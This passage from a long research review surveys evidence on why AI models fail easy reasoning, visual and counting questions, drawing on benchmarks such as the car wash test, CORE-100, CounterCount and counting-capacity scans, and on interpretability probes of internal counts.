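To test whether the models would still fail the easy questions in a different form, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and whenever fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. The logic is the same, but the text no longer resembles the famous puzzle. All nine models in this comparison did better on the rewritten questions, by 11 percentage points on average. GPT-4o rose from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59% and o3 from 75% to 80%. Resemblance to a famous puzzle was therefore part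 of the cause, but not all of it, since o1 still missed 41% of the rewritten questions, which were supposed to be obvious.

The true effect is probably smaller than 11 points. The people making the unpuzzles were told to check that large models still fell back on the original solution, and to try again if they didn't, which lowers scores on the unpuzzles. The researchers also kept a rewritten question only if the model that rewrote it could solve it, which raises scores on the rewritten questions. On these 64 items, o3 did slightly better on the unpuzzles (75%) than on the originals (73%), even though the selection lowers unpuzzle scores.

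Malek and colleagues also wrote programs that generate counting and logic questions of any length. In one task, a model had to pick which of four sets of true and false values makes a logical formula true. With the larger set of symbols, o1 was right every time on short formulas and 35% of the time on the longest, where guessing would give 25%. Models also counted words less accurately as the texts and the lists of words to count grew longer. These results are weaker evidence of a flaw, because the long versions are tedious for people too, and a small chance of error at each step adds up.

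### One problem with different numbers

An early test of variants, GSM-Symbolic (2024), turned grade-school word problems into templates with replaceable numbers. Common models of the time did worse when the numbers changed or when the problem contained irrelevant information. In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) report that stronger models such as GPT-4o did well on the test, but that a single short problem produced much larger effects.

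In one problem, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the question is how many sisters her brother has. The answer is M + 1, because Alice is his sister too. If she has three brothers and six sisters, each brother has seven sisters.

Nezhurina and colleagues wrote four versions that differ only in the two numbers, which never exceed seven. They ran each version at least 30 times per model and prompt. GPT-4 was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another, whether the prompt asked for careful thinking or only a number. GPT-4o averaged 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%, and most other models stayed below 40%. GPT-4's answers were very consistent on some versions, although its average alone could suggest that it was guessing.

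The researchers then kept the description of the family and changed the question. They asked how many brothers Alice's sister has (N), how many siblings Alice has (N + M), and how many girls there are in total (M + 1). The last question is the most useful control because it has the same answer as the original problem and also requires counting Alice as a girl. Models that scored near zero on the original did well on all three, and the large swings mostly disappeared. So these models could do the arithmetic and count Alice among the girls, but often failed to count her among her brother's sisters.

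Ambiguity about whether Alice has half-siblings could explain a low score on all four versions, but not a high score on one and a low score on another. Scores also swung in a version about male and female friends, to which the researchers had added a sentence to remove the ambiguity.

A simple misunderstanding, such as always leaving Alice out, doesn't explain the failures either, because it would cause errors on every version of the problem. GPT-4's failure on a particular pair of numbers was stable across runs and prompts but didn't carry over to other pairs. Its tendency to fail some versions was systematic, since it reappeared in each related problem. An observer could have predicted that GPT-4 would fail some versions of a new problem of this kind, but not which ones.

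Reasoning models did better, but not consistently. On the problem about friends, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 59% and o1-mini 53%, and R1's accuracy varied widely depending on the numbers in the problem. o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 70% on a set of three related problems and varied much less. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's reasoning scored 94% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, but only 0.3% on the problem about friends. All these models date from early 2025 or before.

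Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that some good scores come from training on the published problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved nearly all versions of that problem, which had become public in May, but did badly on an unpublished version that mentions both Alice and her brother Bob. A small Llama model showed the same pattern after the researchers trained it on the published problem. Such training could therefore explain Claude's results, but this remains a guess because a month is a short time for a new problem to enter a model's training data.

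### Walking to the car wash

An everyday choice can also resemble a more common one with a different answer. One example, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, spread on social media in February 2026.

*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) reports a test by Opper, a company that sells access to AI models. Each model had to choose between walking and driving to a car wash and give a reason. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4, chose driving in all ten runs, 15 did so in some runs, and 33 never did. GPT-5 chose driving seven times, while the newer GPT-5.2 never did. Claude Opus 4.5 advised walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

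People get this question wrong too. Opper had 10,000 people make the same choice online, and 71.5% correctly chose driving. Only seven of the 53 models did better. Some people may have clicked without reading, but random clicking could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of the participants had done it. Psychologists have long known of similar errors. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer two, although the ark was Noah's. These human errors make a model's failure on such a question less strange than it looks, but they hardly excuse the 33 models that never answered correctly, since most people did.

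A correct choice doesn't show that a model took the car into account. In the first run of Opper's test, two models from the search company Perplexity recommended driving on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. One of them made the same argument in the next ten runs but chose walking every time.

To find out what drives the choice, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured how seven open models responded to distance. They used the score

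s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

where p is the probability the model gives to each answer. A score of zero means that both are equally probable, and +2.2 means that walking is about nine times as probable. Li and colleagues placed the car wash at 14 distances from ten metres to 100 kilometres. Driving is right at all of them, so a model that treated the car as essential would have a negative score throughout, whatever the distance. For comparison, they asked about going to a coffee shop, where the sensible answer does depend on distance.

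The scores for the car wash and the coffee shop changed with distance in nearly the same way. Needing the car lowered the score by a roughly constant amount, between 2.0 and 10.1 depending on the model. The models therefore responded to the purpose of the trip, but treated it as one consideration to weigh against the short distance. Six of the seven favoured walking at 100 metres and switched to driving between 200 metres and three kilometres.

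The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, favoured driving at every distance when the car was needed. Its preference for walking was only +0.9 even for a coffee shop ten metres away, and needing the car lowered its scores by about 2.5, which was enough to produce the right answer. It still weighed distance against purpose in the same way as the others.

If this account is right, models should make fewer errors when the reason for the wrong choice is weaker. Li and colleagues tested this on 14 models with 19 scenarios, each written in three versions that gave a strong, medium or weak reason for the wrong choice. Accuracy was 70% with the strong reason, 76% with the medium one and 84% with the weak one.

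### Pairs of questions with opposite answers

A model that always recommended driving would pass the car wash test, but it would fail if the person were going there to buy a gift card, because they wouldn't need the car. Li and colleagues therefore built CORE-100, a set of 100 pairs of everyday choices. In each pair, one version has an unstated requirement that decides the answer, and the other changes a word or two to remove that requirement. For example, a couch is too heavy to carry, so replacing it with a lamp removes the requirement.

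They asked ten models each question seven times. The table gives the share of answers that chose the more demanding option, such as driving, for five of the models and for the human raters:

| | When the requirement applies (higher is better) | When it does not (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% |
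| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the first kind of question alone, but fourth when both kinds are included. All ten models assumed a nonexistent requirement more often than they missed a real one. The results are for versions available in July 2026, and companies have released stronger ones since.

Ambiguity is a serious risk in questions like these, and Li and colleagues took more care than most to avoid it. Five people judged each version, and a pair qualified only if at least four of them agreed on the answer to each. Two auditors also checked that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidate scenarios, 100 remained. The human scores in the table come from the same ratings, so they are somewhat inflated. That may be one reason they are so much higher than the 71.5% in Opper's test, where people answered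 a single question quickly.

Models still had particular trouble with questions in which the traveller had to bring an object, answering 73% correctly, compared with 92% to 100% for the other kinds. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time.

*BrainBench*, a set of 100 questions by Tang (2026), points to the same weakness. It has 20 categories of five questions, each built around a different kind of mistake. In one question, the internet is down and the user asks whether to google a solution or call the provider. Tang tested four Claude and four GPT models. They averaged 67% overall but only 40% in the category that includes returning a rental car to an agency across the street. The errors extend to boats, rental cars and tyres, and someone who knew only the car wash question could have predicted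 them, which makes a systematic flaw much more likely than a quirk.

The best model in BrainBench, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered correctly 80.3% of the time and got 74.0% of the questions right on every run. GPT-4o mini scored 39.7% and 24.0% on the same two measures. More accurate models were not always more consistent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had higher accuracy than GPT-5.4 (74.3% against 70.7%), but the share of questions it got right on every run was lower (58.0% against 63.0%).

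Tang describes ten runs per question but reports a total of 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs. Three is more likely, because changes of 26.7 percentage points within a category are possible with 15 answers but not with 50. With ten runs, the share of questions that a model always gets right would probably be lower. Opus's errors were concentrated in certain questions, as were those of the top models on Humanity's First Exam. If its errors had been random, Opus would have answered only about 52% of the questions correctly in all three runs.

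BrainBench has no human baseline, which makes its hardest items difficult to interpret. Every model got the same three questions wrong on every attempt. These questions may be exceptionally good traps, or the answer key may be wrong. One published question asks whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore. The expected answer is to sail, since the boat has to be there, but a boat that needs repair may not be fit to sail.

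### Whether a hint repairs the answer

If a small hint corrects a model's answer, the model presumably already had the necessary knowledge. In *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, Jo (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car wash question 20 times with each of several prompts. The model never answered correctly when given the question alone. Adding details about the user, including the car's model and where it was parked, raised accuracy to 30%. Telling the model to work through the situation, task, action and result raised it to 85%.

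In a follow-up, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with the same instructions. But it answered correctly in only 0% to 30% of trials when the instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind that commercial products use.

Both experiments used only a question to which driving is the right answer, so a prompt could raise the score by making the model recommend driving more often. In the follow-up, all 100 correct answers mentioned that the car had to be there, which makes this explanation less likely for that prompt. But only a question with the opposite answer, such as the one about the gift card, can test it properly.

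Li and colleagues ran such a test with three general prompts on four models. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved a model's ability to distinguish the two kinds of question, by four percentage points. Asking GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering barely changed its accuracy when a requirement applied, but made it wrongly assume a requirement five percentage points more often when none did.

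Stating the requirement outright helped the weaker models more. Compared with adding an irrelevant detail of the same length, it improved Llama 4 Scout's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 12. This supports the view that such models can use the fact when the prompt includes it but don't reliably retrieve it otherwise. Adding the fact is little help to users, because anyone who knows which fact to add already knows the answer.

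Sometimes a model mentions the problem but complies anyway. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 requests that involve something impossible, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, along with numbers that invite a calculation. A model passed only if it identified the problem and didn't produce a plan anyway. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 54.8%, and GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%. GLM-5.1 identified the problem but still complied in 44% of the requests. Models often gave the right information when asked about the same facts without the misleading task.

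Wu and colleagues tried each request on a strong model, rewrote it if the model avoided the trap, and kept requests that caused a failure, so these scores can't show how often such failures happen in ordinary use. The results are more useful as evidence that a model can know a fact and still fail to act on it.

### Pictures that contradict what models know

Researchers can alter a familiar picture so that it visibly contradicts what a model knows. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, added a leg to pictures of animals, a stripe to the Adidas logo and a row to a chessboard, among other changes. They asked neutral questions, such as how many legs the animal has. Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, scored 100% on a set of unaltered pictures but averaged 17% on the altered ones. The 17% includes yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which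 the models did no better than chance. Without those questions, the average was 11%, and for animal legs it was 2%.

About 76% of all answers would have been correct for the familiar version. Removing or changing the background raised average accuracy from 17% to 38%, apparently because it made the subject less recognisable. Repeating the whole test five times changed the average by less than one percentage point, so the errors were not occasional slips. Asking the models to check their answers or to rely only on the picture made little difference.

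The models in that test are old, but newer ones have the same weakness. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 from mid-2026. They made 554 pairs of pictures, such as an ordinary rabbit and one with four ears, and asked multiple-choice questions about the number of ears, wheels or legs. Average accuracy fell from 91.6% on the ordinary pictures to 49.5% on the altered ones. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on the altered ones.

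On altered pictures, 77% of the models' wrong answers gave the usual number, whereas errors from poor counting alone should have been spread over several numbers. The models were also much more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one, giving the usual number for about 65% of the pictures with something removed and 22% to 36% of those with something added. An observer can therefore predict this class of errors, including the specific wrong answer. The same preference for the expected led models to correct the misspelled signs in the experiment by Cheng and colleagues.

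People did far better: the majority answer of 25 people, who saw each altered picture for only a few seconds, was right 97.5% of the time. A majority of 25 would be right about 98% of the time even if each person were right only 70% of the time, independently of the others. The score is therefore evidence that the pictures are clear enough to count from, but not that a single hurried person rarely makes a mistake. In the test by Vo and colleagues, people working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

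Hints helped less than we would expect if the objection were right. When Alzahrani and colleagues warned the models that some images were altered and told them to count only what they saw, average accuracy rose by 4.3 percentage points, to 53.8%. The main results come from models with reasoning switched off, but many products use reasoning by default. Switching it on in four open models raised their accuracy by only 3.8 points on average. Neither result rules out larger gains in stronger models, or in models that can crop and enlarge the picture.

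Developers could also train models on altered pictures. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) describes training two small Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Before training, both scored 0% on the altered animals in Vo and colleagues' test. Afterwards, they scored between 22% and 35%, depending on the model and training method. The gains were smaller and less consistent on altered pictures of other things, such as logos and flags.

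## Evidence from answers on why models miscount letters and items

Models miscount the legs in pictures of five-legged dogs because they default to the usual number. The standard explanation for miscounted letters is different. A model receives text as tokens, without direct access to the letters inside them. This explanation makes two predictions that researchers can test from a model's answers alone. Errors should become more common as tokens get longer, because longer tokens hide more letters, and they should disappear when every letter or item is its own token.

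### Counting letters and locating them

In *CharBench* (2025), Uzan and Pinter tested the first prediction on strings of four to ten characters from a large collection of text. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, four kinds of question and told them to answer with only a number, so the models could not write out their reasoning.

| Question | Average accuracy | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
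| How often does a given letter occur? | 77% | 89% |
| How many different letters are there? | 48% | 66% |
| Where does a letter first occur? | 44% | 65% |
| Where does it last occur? | 32% | 63% |

They then calculated how strongly properties of a word correlated with a correct answer. When the models counted a letter, the correlation with the number of tokens was −0.05 on average, and with the number of letters per token it was −0.14. The word's length (−0.21) and the true count (−0.31) had stronger correlations. A word with four e's tends to be harder than a word with two, largely regardless of how the tokenizer splits it. None of these correlations is strong, and such short words can be split in only a few ways, which limits how much the split could matter in this test.

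The models also made their counting errors on mostly different words. If the tokens were the main problem, models with similar tokenizers should tend to fail on the same words.

The results were different when models had to locate a letter instead of counting it. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of about −0.25 on both questions. A plausible reason is that a model can learn how many e's a token contains as a single fact, whereas finding a position also requires knowing the order of the letters and the lengths of any earlier tokens.

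*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models counted letters worse in words that the tokenizer had split into more pieces, the reverse of the first prediction. Longer words usually have more pieces, so word length may be the real cause.

### Models that can spell a word but not rearrange it

Tokens don't completely prevent models from learning the letters inside them. *CUTE* (Edman, Schmid and Fraser, 2024) tested whether open models of the time could spell the 1,000 most frequent English words of at least three letters, which are usually single tokens. The models spelled them very well, so they had learned the letters from their training text.

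The models did much worse when they had to change the letters. In examples from *StochasTok* (2025), adding a "b" after every "e" in "there" gives "thebreb", and swapping the "t" and the "r" gives "rhete". The models had far less trouble with the same operations on whole words in a sentence, so they understood the instructions. Command R+ scored 73 percentage points higher on inserting words than on inserting letters.

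Edman and colleagues also tested random strings of consonants, which tokenizers split into much smaller pieces than ordinary words (1.6 characters on average, compared with 5.4). The models did at least as well on these strings as on ordinary words in every letter task except joining letters into a string, where a model sometimes turned "c q n r w" into "conquer". This looks like the preference for probable text that McCoy and colleagues found.

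A more recent experiment compares models that differ in what they read. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, trained pairs of models on about the same amount of text. One model in each pair read ordinary tokens and the other read bytes, which in English means one letter at a time. Both then practised tasks like those in CUTE. The table shows results for the largest pair, with three billion parameters each:

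| Task | Token model, real words | Token model, random strings | Byte model, real words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell the word | 82% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete a letter | 41% | 99% | 100% |
| Insert a letter | 32% | 95% | 100% |
| Swap two letters | 18% | 90% | 100% |

The byte model takes a step for every letter, so it does more computation on the same text, which may account for part of its lead. But extra computation can't explain why the token model itself did so much better on random strings. Tokens evidently make it hard to rearrange letters, but neither experiment had the models count letters.

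### Spelling the word out and running code

Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, tested the second prediction on counting. They changed the tokenization so that each letter of the word was its own token, and in other trials put dashes, spaces or commas between the letters. The prediction was that accuracy would jump, but it stayed about the same or fell. Kieran Healy later found the same with "blueberry".

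Uzan and Pinter object to experiments of this kind because, during training, models rarely see words written letter by letter, so the unfamiliar format may cancel out any benefit. Xu and Ma partly answer this objection. They gave the models film reviews written this way, and the models judged whether the reviews were positive almost as well as they did with normal text. The models could therefore read separated letters at least well enough to get the gist.

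GPT-4o counted a letter correctly in 82% of 500 words when it answered directly, and in all 500 when it reasoned first. Separating the letters had not been enough, so the improvement probably came mostly from working through the word in steps and keeping a running total. This would also explain how ChatGPT's voice mode could spell "seventeen" correctly but count only three of its four e's.

Xu and Ma also got perfect counts by asking the models for Python code, even though models specialised in programming were no better than general ones at answering the questions directly. The models already had a reliable method but didn't use it unless asked. These models are from 2024, and newer ones often spell a word out or run code without being told to.

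### How far models can count

Words are an awkward test of the second prediction because models have to recall their spellings. Lists avoid this problem because the items are visible in the input. Venkatesh (2026), in *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, found that small models miscount repeated words and that tokenization accounts for none of the failures.

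*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models on identical lists of 3 to 15 items. Counting was no harder when the items had about four times as many tokens. The models also made different mistakes. Qwen2.5-32B tended to replace an odd number with a nearby even one, so in one comparison it counted every ten-item list correctly but only 5% of the eleven-item lists. When Llama 3.1 70B miscounted a list of common words, its answer was almost always too low. An input problem shared by all the models would not by itself produce such different errors.

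According to *The Position Curse* (2026), Qwen3.5 models with at least nine billion parameters count lists of up to 20 items almost perfectly. Researchers therefore need longer lists to find out where newer models fail.

In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) ran the largest test of this kind. They gave 205 models a row of the letter "a", separated by commas, and asked how many there were. The models had no tools and had to reply with a single number. For each measurement, they started with one letter and added one at a time, asking once at each length, until the model was clearly failing. They tested many models both with and without reasoning, for a total of 296 measurements.

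Every model eventually lost count, except those whose scans ended early for other reasons, such as replies running out of space. The median counting capacity was 50 items, and the maximum was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning. The median rose from 27 for models released in 2024 to 56 for those released in 2026, but newer models are not reliably better. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 had a capacity of 618, while its successor, Opus 4.7, had only 158. The tested models include Claude Fable 5 (317) and GPT-5.6 Sol (about 95) but not GPT-6 or Gemini 4, which may do better.

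### Why one early slip does not set the capacity

Sato's zero-error horizon ends at the first mistake. Dai and Fan rejected this approach because the first mistake is usually an isolated slip. In 284 of the 296 measurements, the model answered correctly at greater lengths. The position of the first mistake also depends on how many questions researchers ask, because each one is another chance for an early error.

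They instead look for the length that best divides the record into a mostly correct part and a mostly wrong part. Suppose a scan covers n lengths and we try a cut after length k. If c₁ answers are correct up to the cut and c₂ after it, the two accuracies are p₁ = c₁/k and p₂ = c₂/(n − k). The log-likelihood of the record is then

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

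The capacity is the k with the highest value, provided that p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it.

Suppose a model answers correctly at lengths 1 to 12, except at length 5, and wrongly at lengths 13 to 20. Its zero-error horizon is 4. A cut after 4 has a log-likelihood of −11.0, because it puts seven correct answers in the part that is supposed to be mostly wrong. A cut after 12 misplaces only the error at length 5 and has a log-likelihood of −3.4. The record is about 1,850 times as likely under this second cut, so the model's capacity is 12.

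A final check helps rule out a boundary that is only noise. The best cut must score more than ln n (3.0 here) higher than a single accuracy for the whole record. The single accuracy, 55%, scores −13.8, so the boundary passes easily.

Each length gets only one question, so the result still varies between scans. Five scans of Claude Sonnet 5 gave capacities between 91 and 100, and five of Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 290 to 394. Dai and Fan don't interpret differences of 20% to 30% between two models, but the difference between a capacity of 50 and one of 300 is far too large to be noise.

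### An abrupt collapse with predictable errors

Fitting a cut would give a boundary even if accuracy declined slowly, so showing that the collapse is sudden takes separate evidence. Dai and Fan scanned ten models five more times around their boundaries and combined the answers. GPT-5.4 was right at least 80% of the time up to 205 items and at most 20% from 216 onward. Across the models, this drop typically spanned about a tenth of a model's capacity.

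Occasional slips can't produce such a steep drop. If a model had the same small chance ε of losing track at each item, its accuracy after n items would be about (1 − ε)ⁿ. If that accuracy were 80% at 205 items, it would still be 79% at 216 and would not fall to 20% until about 1,480.

Many of the wrong answers are also round numbers, whatever the true count, and others are off by a round amount. Beyond its boundary, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers in one scan, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low. The error persisted when Dai and Fan asked for the number in words or as separate digits. When they asked only for the last digit, the model was right at 233 of 240 lengths, which went up to 479. It had evidently kept part of the count but lost a hundred. This model reasons before it answers, so it may have skipped a group of 100 while reasoning, but the mistake does not arise when it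 writes the final number.

Dai and Fan tested 16 models on 11 combinations of item and separator to see whether the choice of symbol matters. Claude Sonnet 5 counted 89 letters separated by commas but only 19 separated by the section sign (§). For Claude Sonnet 4.6 without reasoning, the same change cut the capacity from 370 to 42. A general procedure for counting items should work about equally well with any symbol, so these models apparently don't have one.

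The number of tokens per item doesn't explain the differences either, since it accounted for only about 1% of the variation within models. The models still ranked in much the same order from one combination to the next, and differences between models accounted for 77% of the total variation (on a logarithmic scale). Capacity therefore depends on both the model and the symbols, so a figure such as 89 means little unless the symbols are reported with it.

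### Why reasoning needs landmarks

Reasoning works well for counting letters in a word, but it doesn't reliably raise counting capacity. Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off and found a median change in capacity of zero, although the typical model wrote 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Some models improved, including DeepSeek V3.1, which went from 15 items to at least 84 once Dai and Fan allowed it longer replies. Others got worse. All the comparisons used medium reasoning effort, so they don't rule out gains at higher settings.

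The same kind of reasoning works well on other long tasks. Claude Sonnet 5, with a capacity of 89, could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another. It also applied 320 additions and subtractions to a starting number without losing accuracy. Dai and Fan attribute the difference to landmarks. Every link in a chain of words is different, so a model that writes down the current word can find its place again. When a model writes "50" while counting a row of identical letters, nothing in the row shows which letter was the fiftieth.

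Copying the row out with numbers ("1 a, 2 a, 3 a") doesn't prevent miscounts, because the model still has to stop at the right place. Dai and Fan used a language model to help classify 697 reasoning texts that led to wrong answers. In 247, the model counted its own output instead of the row. Some of these counts ran past the end and others stopped at a round number. One model counted to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual string. Some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the texts are an imperfect record of what the models did.

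If models miscount identical items because they lack landmarks, they should also struggle to copy those items, even though copying requires no arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 5 copied rows of up to 448 items accurately but began to duplicate parts of longer ones, while Gemini 3.7 Flash was accurate up to 420 items and then left out blocks of 50 to 200. *Copying Under Repetition* (2026) reports that leading models copy random strings accurately but fail on repeated ones. In *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as strings of the same length became more repetitive. Both papers' results fit the landmark explanation, and length alone can't explain them.

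Copying errors can also make code return the wrong count. Python correctly counts whatever row it is given, but a model that has to retype 600 identical letters into the program may type too many or too few. The program should read the original text directly.

### Is a long row still an easy question?

Dai and Fan point out that a person with a pencil can count a row of any length. People can make landmarks by crossing off letters or circling groups of ten. Without a pencil, they have to keep their place by eye, and many would probably be off by one or two after 50 identical letters. Few would trust their count of 300. Dai and Fan didn't test any people, so nobody knows how high people could count accurately under the models' conditions.

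Counting a row of 10 or 15 letters is trivially easy, and some models fail at it. Without reasoning, DeepSeek V3.2 had a capacity of 12 letters. A row of 50 is a borderline case. Claude Fable 5 loses count after about 317 letters, and counting a row that long is not an easy task. Its failure is still useful for studying why models miscount, because where it occurs and the wrong answers it produces are so regular.

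### Narrowing down the cause

Counting errors are regular enough to identify a model. Dai and Fan tested eight models that a reseller offered under Claude names. All eight had counting capacities between 460 and 480, while those of the genuine models range from 92 to 622. The eight also gave almost exactly the same answers, including the same mistakes. Dai and Fan inferred that a single model was answering under all eight names, and the reseller later confirmed it. Errors that varied from one conversation to the next could not have supported this inference, so the limit on counting long rows is a systematic flaw.

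But it can't be the whole reason models miscount letters, since "seventeen" has only four e's and even weak models can usually count four items. Counting a letter in a word also requires picking it out from the others. When Dai and Fan mixed other items into the rows, six open models that answered immediately were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they could easily handle in uniform rows. Recalling the spelling can also introduce errors, and the answer "three" doesn't show which step failed.

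The long rows leave a similar question open, because one network might never form an exact count beyond its boundary, while another might form one and lose it before answering. Gemini's correct last digits suggest that at least part of a count can survive, but answers alone can't show where the rest is lost. Dai and Fan found traces of the count inside open models that were already answering wrongly.

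## Evidence from inside the network on why models miscount

A model that never forms the right count needs a different repair from one that forms it and loses it before answering. Researchers can try to tell the two cases apart in open-weight models, where they can record or change the residual stream while the model answers. Several groups did this for counting in 2026, and most concluded that the right count was present inside the network but something near the output kept it from coming out. The count can be read from the network in many cases, but it is much less certain that the model could have used it, so the common summary that the model "knows the answer but doesn't say it" may be too strong.

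### Reading and changing a network's internal state

Take the prompt "The number of i's in 'distribution' is", which should continue with 3. Let h be the vector in the residual stream at one layer and token position. A linear probe tests whether a weighted sum of the numbers in h gives the count. To build one, researchers run the model on many words with known letter counts, save h at one layer, and choose the weights w and the constant b in

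ĉ = w · h + b

so that the estimate ĉ comes close to the true count c. Some fit a classifier instead, with a separate set of weights for each possible count. They then test the probe on words they left out of the fitting. A common score is

R² = 1 − Σ(c − ĉ)² / Σ(c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the average count. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Leaving words out is essential. As Dai and Fan point out, h usually contains more numbers than there are counts to fit, so some set of weights will match the fitted examples perfectly even if h contains nothing about the count.

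The logit lens needs no fitting. It takes h from a middle layer and applies the steps that normally follow the last layer, which gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary. In the example, it shows whether 1, 2 or 3 has the highest logit of the three at that layer. The lens can miss a count that a probe could find, because it detects only what is already in the form the output uses.

To measure how far ahead the right answer is, researchers often use the logit difference:

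Δ = z(correct answer) − average z(rival answers)

If the logits are 4 for "3", 5 for "1" and 2 for "2", then Δ is 4 − 3.5 = 0.5. Δ is positive even though "1" has the highest logit, so a positive Δ doesn't guarantee a correct answer when there are several wrong candidates.

Probes and the lens only observe. To find out what causes an answer, researchers have to change something. Activation patching uses two prompts that differ in one place, such as "The number of a's in apple is" (the clean prompt, with the answer 1) and "The number of p's in apple is" (the corrupted prompt, with the answer 2). Researchers save the internal states from the clean run, copy one of them into the corrupted run, and measure how far the model moves back toward the clean answer:

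restoration = (Δ patched − Δ corrupted) / (Δ clean − Δ corrupted)

All three differences are computed with 1 as the correct answer. If Δ is 2 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 1 after patching, the restoration score is 3/4. A score of zero means the copied state had no effect on Δ, and a negative score means it moved the model further from the clean answer.

Ablation removes a component's contribution by setting its output to zero or replacing it with an average. If the model still gives the wrong answer, it didn't need that component to produce it.

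### Letter counts that fade before the answer

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies probes, the lens and patching to twelve Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with at most nine billion parameters each. The models had to answer in a single forward pass. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%. Most of the models did little better. The Qwen and Gemma models without chat training answered "1" to nearly everything, while the Llama ones spread their answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

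Probes gave the right letter count far more often than the models did. At the last token of the word, they were right more than 80% of the time at most layers, including for words that the model went on to miscount. At the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, probe accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information seems to get lost between the word and the answer. Patching revealed no single attention head that carries this information to the answer. Many heads in many layers each had a small effect, usually under 5%.

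The last layers reportedly suppress the right answer. In Qwen2.5-3B, the final layer's attention heads shifted about 9% of the probability away from the right answer and toward the one the model gave, and the final MLP shifted another 8%. In Llama-3.2-3B, nearly all of the shift, about 7.5%, came from the final MLP.

These figures are weaker evidence of suppression than they look, because they average over about 100 questions that the models got wrong. In early layers, the lens usually gives hardly any probability to any digit, so the gap between the wrong answer and the right one starts near zero. By the last layer the wrong answer must be ahead, so the gap has to open somewhere, even if the right answer never led. Patching gives some independent evidence of suppression. One late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B had a restoration score of about −10% to −15%, so copying in its state from the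 clean run made the clean answer less likely.

### Ten apples, layer by layer

Venkatesh followed a single error through the network. The prompt contains the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, and asks how often it appears. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model with 16 layers, answers 8. The logit lens shows which number leads at three points in each layer:

| Layer | On entering | After attention | After the MLP |
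|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 1 | 12 |
| 13 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 14 | 12 | 12 | 8 |
| 15 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 16 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The MLP at layer 14 changes the top candidate from 12 to 8, and 8 stays on top after that. The correct answer, 10, is among the top five candidates from layer 14 onward but never ranks first.

For every list length tested from 8 to 15, the leading number was 12 before this MLP and 8 after it, so neither number changed with the list's length. Venkatesh describes the MLP as overwriting a correctly encoded count, but there was no correct count to overwrite in a form the lens can read.

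The evidence for a correct internal count is the probe's R² of 0.997 at layer 14. Venkatesh had only 13 prompts, with 3 to 15 repetitions, and tested the probe on each prompt after fitting it to the other twelve. At the embedding layer, before any computation, R² was −0.17, which is the score for always guessing the average of the other twelve counts. This is expected because all the prompts end in the same token. By the end of the first layer, R² was above 0.99.

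With so few prompts, it is hard to tell what the probe measures. Each extra "apple" adds one token, so the count and the length of the prompt rise together. Transformers track positions for many purposes, and a probe that picked up the length would score as well as one that picked up the number of apples. The difference matters because Qwen2.5-3B counts ten apples correctly but still answers 10 when a banana replaces one of them.

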